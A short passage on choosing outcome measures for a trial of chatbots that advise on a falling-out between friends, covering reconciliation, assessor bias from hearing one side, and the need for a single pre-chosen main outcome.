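Reconciliation is easy to record, but it isn't always a good outcome, since some people are better off leaving a friendship. The assessors' first reading helps because researchers can use it to examine separately the cases in which the participant seemed to be at fault. But the assessors have heard only one side, so some of their labels will be wrong.

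The man's conduct, such as whether he apologised or withdrew what he told their mutual friends, is closer to what the advice was about. A wellbeing questionnaire would measure his welfare but not hers. The researchers should choose one main outcome before the trial starts, because if they use many measures, at least one is likely to favour one of the chatbots by chance.
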